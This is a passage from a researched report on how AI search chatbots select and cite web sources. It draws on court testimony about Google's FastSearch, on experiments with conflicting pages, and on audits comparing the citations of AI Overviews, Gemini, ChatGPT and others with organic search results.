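A direct test would use questions whose best source is old but still valid, and record whether each engine cites it. *TEMPO* (2026) comes fairly close. Its 1,730 queries, from 13 fields, require evidence from particular periods. When a question compares two periods, *TEMPO* checks whether the top results cover both. An engine that always ranked the newest pages first would do badly on such questions.

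Publishers could help by showing when someone last checked a page as well as when it first appeared. The council could then mark its 2009 fence page as reviewed in 2026 without changing the text. But a content farm could add the same review date to a page nobody has checked.

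## From retrieved pages to a chatbot's answer

A chatbot with web search may find thousands of pages and cite only three or four. Retrieval is one of several steps that narrow the choice, so a page that a dense retriever ranks highly can still go uncited.

### One question, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should I take a daily aspirin to prevent a heart attack?" The steps below are common in RAG products, although some skip or combine them. The counts are invented.

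| Step | What is left | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | The whole index | Every page, if the model answers from memory |
| Write queries | 3 queries | Pages that match only wordings the model didn't try |
| First search | 3,000 results, covering 2,200 different pages | Pages outside the index or too far down the ranking |
| Rerank | 30 pages | 2,170 pages |
| Open the pages | 24 pages | 6 pages that block the chatbot or fail to load |
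| Select passages | 12 passages from 8 pages | 16 pages, and most of the text of the other 8 |
| Write the answer | Information from 5 pages | 3 pages that the model read but didn't use |
| Add citations | 3 pages | 2 pages that the answer uses without credit |

The chatbot cites about one in 730 of the pages it found. The five pages from the aspirin example could drop out at different steps. Only an embedding search finds the forum post, and the reranker removes it. The reranker also removes the supplement seller's blog if it takes the site's reputation into account. The cardiologist's essay gets further, but the model receives only the passage that best matches the question. That passage explains the new advice, and the criticism comes later in the essay, so the answer could cite the essay in support of advice its author rejects. The hospital's dated page and the health agency's page both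 reach the model, which has to choose between them.

Small disadvantages compound over this many steps. The table lists six cuts from the first search onward. If informal pages were 10% less likely than other pages to survive each cut, they would be only 53% (0.9⁶) as likely to be cited.

### Searching, or answering from memory

A language model's training data ends at a cutoff date. Models are also reasonably accurate on subjects that come up often in training but less reliable on lesser-known ones, according to the remedies ruling in the Google antitrust case (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). A model that answers the aspirin question from memory could therefore repeat the older advice, if that was more common in its training data. It would almost certainly have no information about a chemical leak in one town's water supply. A Microsoft witness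 told the court that a model without search usually still produces an answer, so users may get no warning of these gaps.

In the industry, "grounding" means having a model consult outside information, and RAG is one way to do it. The court found that grounding reduces invented facts but doesn't eliminate them. Kim and colleagues measured the bias that language models add to retrieved documents and found that the model's memory still affects the answer.

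When a chatbot searches, it usually writes its own queries. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, sends its query to the search engine Bing and reads the results. Michael Schechter, who works on Bing, testified in the case against Google that if few people use Bing for local searches, Copilot may not have enough examples to write a good query about nearby pizza restaurants.

Searching with several queries should find more sources, but the extra pages may not reach the model. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites an evaluation by Medrano and colleagues (2026) in which several queries found more relevant material, but reranking and the model's limited input length could erase the gain. Chen and Choi got better viewpoint coverage from extra queries, and that improvement could disappear in the same way.

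### Missing pages and partial pages

The first search can find only what is in its index, and chatbots use different indexes. OpenAI was building its own when Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, testified in 2025 in the case against Google in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The company aimed to answer 80% of queries with its index but had not yet reached that level. The other 20% are mostly rare, specific queries that need obscure sources, and Turley said OpenAI may not know that such a source exists. He estimated that slightly more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on rare queries.

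For small institutions, having pages missing from the index is a more basic problem than anything in the embedding formulas. If a water board's notice isn't indexed, it has no embedding to compare with a query. A court ordered Google to give qualified competitors some data from its index, including page addresses and the dates Google last crawled them, which could help those competitors find pages missing from their own indexes.

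Publishers also withhold their own pages from chatbots. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a February 2025 test by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, reports that a publisher could keep its pages from Gemini, Google's chatbot, and still appear in Google Search. Copilot used the same crawler as Bing, so a publisher that blocked one also disappeared from the other.

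Even when a chatbot opens a page, the model may receive only part of it. Perplexity, for example, retrieves short extracts and ranks them. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) imitated this step by dividing each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and keeping only the window whose embedding had the highest dot product with the question's. The model would then receive a fifth of a 2,560-token page.

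Tannenbaum, who works for a company that monitors AI citations, groups all these steps into two factors:

P(cited) = P(reaches the model) × P(cited if it reaches the model)

Suppose two chatbots each cite a health agency's page half the time when they receive it. If one receives the page in 80% of searches and the other in 10%, they cite it in 40% and 5% of searches. An experiment that gives a model a fixed set of pages measures only how often the model cites the pages it receives, so it would find no difference between the two chatbots.

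### How Google finds pages for Gemini

Court records describe two ways Google finds pages. Nayak explained ordinary search at the trial in October 2023. The core of the index is like the one at the back of a book, with a list of pages for each word. Google looks for pages that appear on the lists for all the words in the query. The lists are too long to read to the end, so Google puts pages that are likely to be good near the start, and it has used PageRank for this in the past. Google could therefore leave out a page with few links before any detailed scoring began.

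This search produces tens of thousands of pages. Google then narrows these to several hundred using many signals, including links, clicks and location, and machine-learning models score the remaining pages more closely. RankEmbed, the dense retriever described earlier, also adds pages to the first search's results. But Nayak agreed that most retrieval happened in the older, word-based system.

Google uses a different system, FastSearch, to ground its Gemini models. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, FastSearch draws on RankEmbed signals and produces a shortened, ranked list of web results for the model. It is faster than ordinary search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower quality.

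| | Ordinary Google Search | FastSearch |
|---|---|---|
| First search | Mainly lists of words, with extra pages from RankEmbed | Based on RankEmbed signals |
| Pages retrieved | Tens of thousands | Fewer, but the ruling gives no number |
| Direct use of links | Anchor text and PageRank | None mentioned |
| Quality of results | Higher | Lower |

The trade publication Search Engine Journal took this passage to mean that links don't play their usual role in choosing pages for AI Overviews, but the ruling doesn't establish that. It describes AI Overviews as built on a branch of the Gemini family, so the general statement about Gemini models may apply to them. However, the details that follow concern only the Gemini app and Vertex AI, a service Google sells to other companies.

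The ruling also leaves open the possibility that FastSearch itself uses links, since a system based on RankEmbed signals may use other signals too. According to notes of the call with Nayak, released by the U.S. Department of Justice, RankEmbed's embeddings take account of meaning "in addition to other signals", which the notes don't name.

Links may also indirectly affect how fresh Gemini's copy of a page is. Elizabeth Reid, a vice-president of search at Google, agreed in court that the Gemini app uses parts of Google's ordinary web index through FastSearch. Google decides how often to crawl a page partly by its quality and popularity, and PageRank contributes to the quality score.

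Links may also affect RankEmbed indirectly, through its training. The search logs used to train it record what people did with results that Google had already ranked. The U.S. Department of Justice's notes of the call with Kim list links as one of three basic ingredients of Google's relevance score, along with the words on the page and clicks. If well-linked sites ranked higher and so received more clicks, RankEmbed may have learned to favour text that resembles theirs. This is an inference, and only Google could test it, by training the model without those logs.

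The records show that embeddings are more central to grounding Gemini than to ordinary Google Search. The experiments on dense retrievers, including those on early answers and machine-written text, are therefore probably more relevant to Gemini. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because Vertex customers receive information from the FastSearch results but not the ranked list. The evidence also dates from early 2025, when Google was already rethinking its whole search system around language models.

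### When the pages disagree

According to Schechter, chatbots treat search results as fact. That works only if the results agree.

Wan and colleagues studied how models choose between conflicting pages. They had GPT-4 write questions on which websites disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for statements of each side. For the main model, LLaMA-2 Chat, this produced 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs averaging 365 words. In each trial, a model read one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", then answered the question using only those two texts.

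They scored each paragraph by its win rate, the share of trials in which the model's answer agreed with it. For example, a paragraph might be paired with six opposing paragraphs, with each pair shown in both orders. If the model's answer agrees with it in nine of the 12 trials, its win rate is 75%. Showing both orders matters because models can favour a text just because of its position.

A paragraph's match to the question predicted its win rate much better than its style did. The researchers then edited the paragraphs to test this directly. Because any edit might change the result, they compared the effect of each edit with that of adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding an opening statement that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the text sound more confident usually had little effect or lowered the win rate.

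Ignoring references isn't necessarily a fault, because a content farm can attach them to false claims. But an opening line that repeats the question is even easier to add and isn't evidence that the page is right. In the aspirin example, a preference for such openings would help the hospital's outdated page against the agency's more technical one. The retriever and the language model could then favour the same page for the same reason, and the language model would not correct the retriever's mistake.

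An important limit of the experiment is that Wan and colleagues removed web addresses, dates and page headings, so a model could recognise a government page only from the text of the paragraph. The models, which also included GPT-4, Claude Instant, Vicuna and WizardLM, date from 2023.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested how thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, handle conflicting information when they are given its sources. The sources were of different types and had invented names, so the models could not rely on what they had learned about particular newspapers or agencies. The models favored information from institutions such as governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media.

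This suggests that developers could help authoritative sources simply by telling the model who published each passage. However, repeating the information from a less credible source reversed the preference. In the earlier example of the copied press release, a reader who mistook three copies for independent reports would be 98% confident instead of 80%.

Schuster also developed a method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences. Repetition may be common in practice, because a search that returns the passages closest to the question is likely to return several versions of the same claim.

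Relevance still seems to matter in newer models. In a 2026 experiment described by Tannenbaum, Vishwakarma and colleagues gave models two documents at a time. A document's relevance to the topic and its position in the model's input were among the strongest predictors of which one the model cited first. A search engine's ranking can therefore influence an answer even after the pages reach the model. In a 2026 study by Bajemon and Rochet, relevance to the question predicted citation order much better than general page-quality scores, which were only weakly related to it.

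### Pages read and pages cited

A citation shows that the chatbot displayed a link, but not how much the page contributed to the answer or whether other pages contributed more.

Strauss and colleagues (2025) compared the pages that models appeared to visit with the pages they cited, using about 14,000 conversations from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Tannenbaum reports that they found a substantial gap, which varied in size by model. The study covered models with web search available by 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

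The gap between the pages a chatbot visits and the pages it cites can be harmless. If eight health sites give the same advice, a reader needs only one or two links to check it. But if the answer takes a particular fact from a page and leaves out the link, the reader can't check the fact and the publisher loses a possible visitor. Counting visited and cited pages can't distinguish these cases. Researchers would need to measure each page's influence on the answer, for example by removing the page and asking the model again.

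An answer can also cite pages that are missing from the search results. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined Google's AI Overviews on questions about subjects such as health and money. AI Overviews cited machine-written pages more often than human-written ones, even among pages with the same search rank. Citations to pages outside the retrieved results explained most of the difference, which was largest at the highest positions.

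This evidence comes from a live product, unlike the laboratory tests of machine-written text described earlier, but it doesn't establish that machine wording makes a page more likely to be cited. AI Overviews may run extra queries whose results include more machine-written pages, or use a different ranking from the one people see. The finding also depends on correctly identifying which pages a machine wrote. Still, it shows that the organic results for a question don't fully predict what the written answer will cite.

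### Finding the source of a quotation

The Tow Center tested whether chatbots could identify and link to a known source. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight chatbots an extract from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. This made 1,600 queries. The chatbots, tested in February 2025, were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2 and a test version of Grok 3.

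More than 60% of the answers were wrong, including 37% of Perplexity's and 94% of Grok 3's. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers. The paid products, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more correct answers than their cheaper versions but also more wrong ones, mainly because they were less likely to decline to answer.

The test favored ordinary search over chatbots, because the researchers used only extracts for which Google returned the original article in its top three results. Exact quotations also suit keyword search, since the original page contains every word of the query. A system that searches by meaning might return another outlet's report of the same event. The researchers saw only the chatbots' answers, so the test can't show whether this caused their errors.

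Few people use chatbots to trace quotations, and the researchers ran each query only once. The error rates they found shouldn't be applied to ordinary questions or to the products of late 2026. But the test revealed kinds of failure that an audit of cited websites could miss.

Some of the links that chatbots cite don't work. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and some links went to invented addresses even when the chatbot had identified the right article. A system that copied each address from its search results would be unlikely to make this mistake, so the model probably wrote some of the addresses itself. An audit that recorded only the site's name would still count such a link as a citation of that publisher.

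Permission to use the articles didn't guarantee a correct link either. The *San Francisco Chronicle* allowed OpenAI's crawler, and its owner had a content agreement with the company, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten articles and gave no link to it. Conversely, Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of 90 extracts from publishers that had blocked it. It may have ignored the block or found the text elsewhere.

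When a publisher blocks a chatbot's crawler, the chatbot may still cite copies of the publisher's articles on other sites. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article. Perplexity Pro linked to republished versions of three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles, although it had a partnership with the newspaper. The copy may have the same text, but the original publisher loses the visit, and later corrections may never reach the copy.

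## Audits of which websites AI search cites

Each query in the Tow Center's test had one correct source, but most questions have many acceptable ones. Larger audits therefore run the same queries through AI search and a conventional search engine, then compare the pages each returns.

### How much Google's own products overlap

In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared Google's organic results, its AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search enabled. They ran 11,500 queries on 7 and 8 December 2025, including real searches, product searches, local searches and complicated questions from Reddit. All three products returned sources for 7,439 of the queries.

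The researchers measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages in the two lists combined. Two lists of nine pages that have three in common score 3/15, or 0.20.

| Products compared | All queries | Real searches | Reddit questions | Product searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews and organic results | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
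| Gemini and organic results | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Each product returned about nine sources per query, so a score of 0.18 means two or three shared pages. The two AI products overlapped least, even though both are Google's and use Gemini models.

The results of two conventional search engines, Google and Bing, differed at least as much as those of conventional and AI search. On 100 of the queries, the researchers compared Google's organic results with Bing's using rank-biased overlap, a similar measure that gives more weight to the top of each list. Google and Bing scored 0.14. In the main test, Google's organic results scored 0.23 with AI Overviews and 0.21 with Gemini. Grossman and colleagues point out that the difference between Google and Bing used to matter less because few people used Bing.

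### Popular sites and official sites

Grossman and colleagues then looked up each site in Tranco, a public ranking of websites by popularity. The table shows how often the source was in the top 1,000.

| | Organic results | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source listed | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| All sources listed | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |

AI Overviews cited popular sites almost as often as organic search did, but put them first less often. First place may mean different things in the two, because the top organic result is the page Google ranks highest, while the first link in an AI Overview may simply support the opening sentence. The order still affects what people see, though, because Google shows three of an AI Overview's sources without a further click.

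The researchers also compared the sources for each query, controlling for popularity, subject and other features. Both AI products were less likely than organic search to cite government and education sites. They were also less likely to cite popular sites, especially those ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th, which have many visitors but are often not household names.

AI Overviews cited two of Google's own sites, google.com and YouTube, more often than organic search did, and Gemini cited YouTube slightly more often. The audit can't show whether Google favours its own sites or whether its AI products just use video more.

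### Publishers that block Google's AI crawler

Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that organic search and AI Overviews had each returned for at least 20 queries. They included *The New York Times*, CNN, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*. Gemini also never cited Facebook, Instagram, Yelp or Tripadvisor. All of these sites block Google-Extended, the crawler name that publishers can block to keep Gemini from training on their pages or using them in answers.

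Publishers' decisions to block access therefore explain some of Gemini's shift away from popular sites. They probably don't explain all of it, because popular sites still did worse after the statistical comparison accounted for blocking.

AI Overviews also cited the blocking sites less than organic search did. This is harder to explain, because Google says that blocking Google-Extended affects neither search rankings nor AI Overviews. These publishers may also use other restrictions. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) explains that publishers could limit how AI Overviews used their pages with settings that also affected ordinary search, such as a ban on showing extracts. Newspapers that object to AI training seem more likely than most sites to choose such settings, but nobody has tested this explanation.

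### Sources from beyond the first page

Kirsten and colleagues compared organic Google results with five AI systems in September 2025, using 4,706 queries on politics, science, shopping and everyday subjects. The systems were AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity Sonar and two versions of GPT-4o, one that always searched and one that could answer without searching. The researchers collected Google's top 100 results instead of the usual ten to check whether the AI systems used lower-ranked pages.

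Xu and colleagues tested AI Overviews alone in a larger, more recent study. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States, about half of them on sport. An AI Overview appeared for 7,583 of these searches.

The audits report very different amounts of overlap between AI Overviews and organic results, mainly because they count different things.

| Audit | What it counts | Overlap |
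|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | Pages in both lists, as a share of pages in either | 18% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | AI Overview sites that are in Google's top 10 | 47% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overview sites that are in Google's top 10 | 48% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overview sites anywhere on the first page | 70% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | AI Overview sites that are in Google's top 100 | 73% |

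Two audits that used the same measure got almost the same result, despite using different queries six months apart. About half the sites cited in an AI Overview also appear in the top ten search results, and roughly a quarter are not in the top 100.

Xu and colleagues also found that citations in AI Overviews were less concentrated among a few sites than links on the first page were. The 100 most frequent sites received 57.1% of the citations and 72.3% of the links. However, the first pages in their study averaged about 32 links, and half of all the links went to social media and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube. A comparison with ten ordinary results might have shown a smaller difference.

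The credibility comparison also depended on the baseline. On a 0-to-1 scale that combines several ratings of news sites, sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.73 and those on the full first page averaged 0.61. But the first link on the page averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for AI Overviews on the same queries. AI Overviews would therefore give slightly less credible sources to someone who normally opens only the top result, but more credible ones to someone who opens links from all over the page.

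### The same topics from fewer sources

Answers drawn from a wider range of sites did not cover more topics. Kirsten and colleagues had a language model list the main concepts in all the systems' responses to a query, then check which ones each response mentioned. Organic results covered 78% of the concepts on average, and the AI systems covered 71% to 78%. The first five organic results were usually enough for high coverage.

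The version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search covered 71% of topics but cited only about one link for every four answers, so it must have drawn most of the material from its training data. Topic coverage is therefore a poor measure of how many sources contributed to an answer.

AI search did worse when the question was unclear. On the 10% of queries where the systems agreed least, organic results covered 67% of the concepts, AI Overviews 55% and the same version of GPT-4o 48%. Many of these queries were incomplete or ambiguous, such as "when did Queen Elizabeth". A written answer often covers only one meaning of such a query, while a list of results can include pages for several.

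These figures underestimate what organic search offers, because the researchers counted only the concepts in the titles and snippets on the results page. When they used the full text of the pages for 60 queries, organic results covered 95% of the concepts, while the AI systems covered between 50% and 67%. Some of the additional material was barely relevant, such as the Cold War for a question about when Tetris was created.

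An answer can cover a topic without covering the positions on it, for example by mentioning the side effects of aspirin but not that experts disagree about them. Kirsten and colleagues came closer to measuring positions with 209 yes-or-no questions from real chatbot users. All ten organic results gave the same kind of answer (yes, no or mixed) for only 16% of the questions, while the AI systems gave a plain yes or no 74% of the time. Some of the disagreement among organic results may come from extracts that don't address the question, but a list of results still makes disagreement easier to see than a single answer does.

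### Six AI products and two search engines

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode with Google and Bing. Most of the 55,936 queries came from subjects trending in the United States in July and August 2025.

Of all the sites that appeared, 37% appeared only in AI search, 38% in both AI and conventional search, and 25% only in conventional search (Google or Bing). The AI-only share is partly a result of the study's design, because six AI products have more chances than two conventional search engines to return a site found nowhere else.

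AI search answers cited an average of 4.3 pages each, compared with 10.3 in conventional results. Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%.

Only one of the six AI search products, ChatGPT, cited more popular sites than Google, but three cited more popular sites than Bing. The median popularity rank was 746 for sites in Google's results and 2,412 for those in Bing's. ChatGPT's median was 713, Perplexity's was 1,362 and AI Mode's was 1,809. Copilot and Gemini cited the least popular sites, with medians of about 3,900 and 3,800.

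AI answers cited fewer sources, but this did not make the sources more credible. Zhang and colleagues took ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, and put them on a scale from −10 to 10. Google's sources averaged 2.5, Bing's 4.4, and those of the AI products between 2.2 and 3.2.

A few sites had a large effect on these averages. Wikipedia, rated −0.9, accounted for nearly a third of all rated sources. Bing's own site, rated 6.3, accounted for 28% of Bing's rated sources. An engine could therefore improve its average by linking to itself more and to Wikipedia less, with little benefit to readers.

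### Reviewers, brands and forums

The University of Toronto study by Chen and colleagues also compared the sites that AI products cited with those in Google's top ten for 1,000 shopping queries, such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones". The Jaccard similarity between the two sets of sites was 0.04 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for Gemini, 0.13 for Claude and 0.15 for Perplexity. For more than half the queries, GPT-4o and Google had no site in common.

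Google and the AI products also cited different kinds of sites. On 300 queries about consumer electronics, social media and forums made up 34% of Google's sources, 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude's. Independent media, such as review sites and magazines, made up 41% of Google's sources and 46% to 65% of the AI products'. For queries about buying something, companies' own sites made up 52% to 68% of the AI products' sources.

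The group's earlier paper, by Chen and Chen, reported the same preference for independent media. The audit by Xu and colleagues is separate evidence that AI search cites fewer forums and social media sites, which made up 14.2% of the citations in AI Overviews, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page of search results. Dense retrievers can find a forum post about a "little blood-thinning pill", but AI search products seem to cite such posts less often than ordinary search links to them.

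Citation counts may also overstate the influence of informal sources. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of five AI systems on 11,000 real queries. Wikipedia was the most-cited site and contributed disproportionately to the written answers, while social media contributed less to AI Overviews than its share of citations suggests.

The Toronto researchers also gave GPT-4o extracts from web pages and asked it to rank products and services, to test how much it relied on the extracts. On average, 16% of the names it listed appeared in none of them, so it must have added those names from memory. When the researchers swapped two names throughout the extracts, well-known names moved by an average of 2.6 places and lesser-known ones, such as family law firms in Toronto, by 4.6.

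They took the difference as a sign that the model relies more on memory for famous names. However, shuffling the extracts without changing their wording moved the names by 2.3 and 4.2 places, so most of the movement after the swap may have had nothing to do with the sources' content.

### Conflicting evidence on small sites

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 12,000 Google queries in 2024 and repeated them in 2025, collecting 2.8 million results from 243 countries. Compared with ordinary results, AI Overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most visited sites and less often to less visited ones. They also cited more sites with low credibility ratings.

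Geography may explain part of the conflict. In their main test, Grossman and colleagues simulated searches from one city, Newark, New Jersey. A small country's leading newspaper can rank low in a worldwide popularity ranking. If organic search returns more local sites than AI Overviews do, a global audit would show AI Overviews favouring popular sites, even if an American audit showed no such preference. This is a hypothesis, but Grossman and colleagues found a gap of only 1.3 percentage points across all sources, so a modest change in countries or queries could reverse it.

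The evidence is more consistent for individual chatbots than for AI search as a whole. Gemini cited less popular sites than Google's organic results did in audits by Grossman et al., Kirsten et al. and Zhang et al. In the Zhang et al. audit, ChatGPT cited sites about as popular as Google's, so the effect of AI search on small sites depends on the chatbot.

### More sites overall, fewer in each answer

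AI search can spread its citations across many sites even if each answer cites only a few. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that the 25 most-cited sites received 16% to 32% of the citations from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot. Between 72% and 88% of the sites each product cited received at most two citations.

Suppose people ask 100 different questions. For each one, a conventional engine lists ten sites, eight from a group of 20 large sites and two that specialise in the question. AI search cites four, one large and three specialist. No specialist site appears for more than one question. One site in ten, chosen at random, supports a minority viewpoint.

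| | Conventional search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Sites per question | 10 | 4 |
| Share of places held by the 20 large sites | 80% | 25% |
| Different sites across all 100 questions | 220 | 320 |
| Questions with at least one dissenting source | About 65 | About 34 |

AI search cites 45% more sites overall and gives large sites a much smaller share of the space, which could benefit publishers of specialist pages. But someone who asks one question sees fewer sources and is about half as likely to encounter the minority viewpoint.

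The figures are invented, but real audits show a similar combination. Zhang and colleagues found that many sites appeared only in AI search, and that AI search used fewer sources per answer. In every subject they tested, Aral and colleagues found AI answers less varied in content than ordinary results, even after rewriting both in the same style.

### When the same question gets different sources

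AI search can also cite different pages when someone repeats a question. Each figure in this table is the Jaccard similarity between two sets of sources for the same query. The studies used different queries, so the figures show only a rough pattern.

| Time between searches | AI search | Organic results |
|---|---|---|
| None (Grossman and colleagues) | 0.66 for AI Overviews, 0.46 for Gemini | 0.78 |
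| One day (*Don't Measure Once* (2026)) | 0.34 to 0.42 | Not tested |
| About two months (Kirsten and colleagues) | 0.18 for AI Overviews | 0.45 |

Tannenbaum found a similar overnight change in June 2026, when 67% of the cited pages differed from the day before, although the test used only 15 questions about marketing software. On the second day, ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited almost none of the same pages, with an average similarity of 0.008, and each product's citations were far more similar to its own from the day before than to its competitors'.

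Small changes in a query's wording can also change the results. Grossman and colleagues made minor edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's". For AI Overviews, rank-biased overlap fell from 0.69 between two identical searches to 0.49 between the original and edited versions. For organic results it fell from 0.86 to 0.74, and for Gemini it barely changed.

This variation can arise because the language model writes different search queries each time, the search results change, or the model chooses different passages from the same results. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) followed ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for 90 days from July to September 2026 and examined why they cited some pages of a website more than others. Within a two-week period, about two-thirds of the differences between pages were repeatable. Ten weeks later, the share that persisted was 14% for ChatGPT,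 29% for Gemini and zero for Perplexity. The paper attributes this change to new searches for every answer and to search results that change over the weeks.

Suppose 12 pages could support an answer equally well and an AI search product picks four of them at random each time. Two people who ask the same question would see sets with an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.22. An audit that combined many searches would find all 12 pages, even though each person saw only four.

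*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, reports that identical queries often retrieved different sources but produced similarly worded answers. Results were less stable for small communities than for large ones, so audits of popular subjects may overstate how consistent AI search is.

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, found a similar contrast between languages. In June and July 2026, they submitted 500 questions to the two search engines in English and Chinese. Google's AI Overviews cited 5,341 sites across the two languages, but only 179 appeared in both. The answers to matching questions were still fairly close in meaning, with a median cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.81 across the settings compared. Baidu's citations were much more concentrated than Google's. One site received 27% of them, and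 several of Baidu's own services were among the most cited.

Sometimes the answer itself changes when the same question is repeated. When Kirsten and colleagues asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, Google's AI Overview gave the answer "no", then "yes" five minutes later. Across their 209 yes-or-no questions, 9% to 27% of answers changed category within five minutes, depending on the product, even though they had chosen settings to reduce randomness where possible. Some changes were from a plain answer to a mixed one, so not all were contradictions.

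### Why the difference can't be traced to embeddings

Gemini's results seem to fit the prediction that a move from links to embeddings would help pages with few links. Court records suggest that Gemini relies more on embeddings to find pages than ordinary Google Search does, and Gemini cited fewer popular sites than organic search or AI Overviews. But the audits compare whole products, and Gemini differs from Google Search in several other ways that could explain the result.

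Some of the web's most popular sites did not appear in Gemini because their publishers had blocked it. Gemini also rewrites questions before searching. In the tests by Kirsten and colleagues, it turned a question about the goals of the Make America Healthy Again Commission into two shorter queries, one with "goals" and one with "objectives". Even a keyword engine would have returned different pages for these two queries. A language model then chose which pages to cite. Each of these steps could favour less popular sites even without embeddings.

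The low overlap between Google and Bing is another reason for caution. Two engines can return very different pages because they have different indexes, user data and ranking weights. Many of the AI products in the audits differ from Google's organic search in all three.

Google could isolate the effect of embeddings by changing only the retriever in one of its products, as researchers do in the laboratory experiments described earlier.

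## Audits of political, health and unreliable sources

Two search products can cite different websites and serve readers equally well if both sets of sites are reliable. Some auditors have therefore rated the sources that AI search cites on politics and health, and others have checked how often it cites machine-written pages or state propaganda.

### News outlets in AI answers

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed about 24,000 conversations from March to May 2025. The conversations came from a website where people put a question to two AI search models and choose the better answer. The 12 models in this dataset made 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets.

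| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News citations | 7,643 | 5,396 | 19,826 |
| Different news outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share of news citations going to the top 20 outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Centre outlets | 85.2% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Rated outlets that count as high-quality | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

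(The paper's text gives the centre figures for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but then the shares for each company don't add up to 100%.)

OpenAI's models concentrated their news citations most heavily on a few outlets, with Reuters and the Associated Press alone receiving 35%. OpenAI's models made more news citations than Google's but cited fewer outlets.

Few of the outlets had poor reliability ratings. OpenAI's answers cited the narrowest selection of outlets, which also had the best ratings. Users' preferences gave the companies little reason to change the variety or reliability of their sources. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, people mostly preferred the longer answer, and neither the lean nor the quality of the outlets had a clear effect on their choice.

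### What "left-leaning" means

Yang's lean scores are based on who shares an outlet's links, using an earlier project that matched more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts to American voter registration records. An outlet scores −1 if only Democrats share it and 1 if only Republicans do. Yang counted outlets between −0.33 and 0.33 as centre.

By this measure, *The New York Times*, CNN and *The Guardian* are centre outlets. The left-leaning group includes *El País*, *Le Monde*, the Chinese web portal Sina, the Russian business site RBC and BioMed Central, which publishes medical journals. The score describes an outlet's American audience, which may have little to do with the outlet's politics, especially if the outlet is foreign. Democrats may well share medical papers more than Republicans do, for example, without the papers being left-wing.

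Even so, right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2% of any company's news citations, and a few odd labels on the left can't explain that. Yang calls the result a pronounced liberal bias. But the study had no ordinary search results for the same questions to compare against, so it can't show whether AI search increased the imbalance or reproduced one that already existed. The audit of Google's Top Stories described earlier found that left-leaning outlets had already published more on the topics it tested.

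Aral and colleagues did compare AI Overviews with ordinary Google results, and found that AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. This finding and Yang's can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. For example, if 35% of the ordinary results were left-leaning and 5% right-leaning, and the figures for AI Overviews were 25% and 8%, AI Overviews would lean less to the left than the ordinary results but still cite about three times as many left-leaning sources as right-leaning ones. The two studies also used different labels. Aral and colleagues took theirs from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose staff judge each outlet's content.

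Yang cites another comparison that had similar results. Jaidka and Furniturewala (2025) sent more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries with elections to Google News and to a search tool built on GPT-4o. The AI tool's sources were slightly less left-leaning than Google News's, but more of them were low quality.

### Politicians, debates and breaking news

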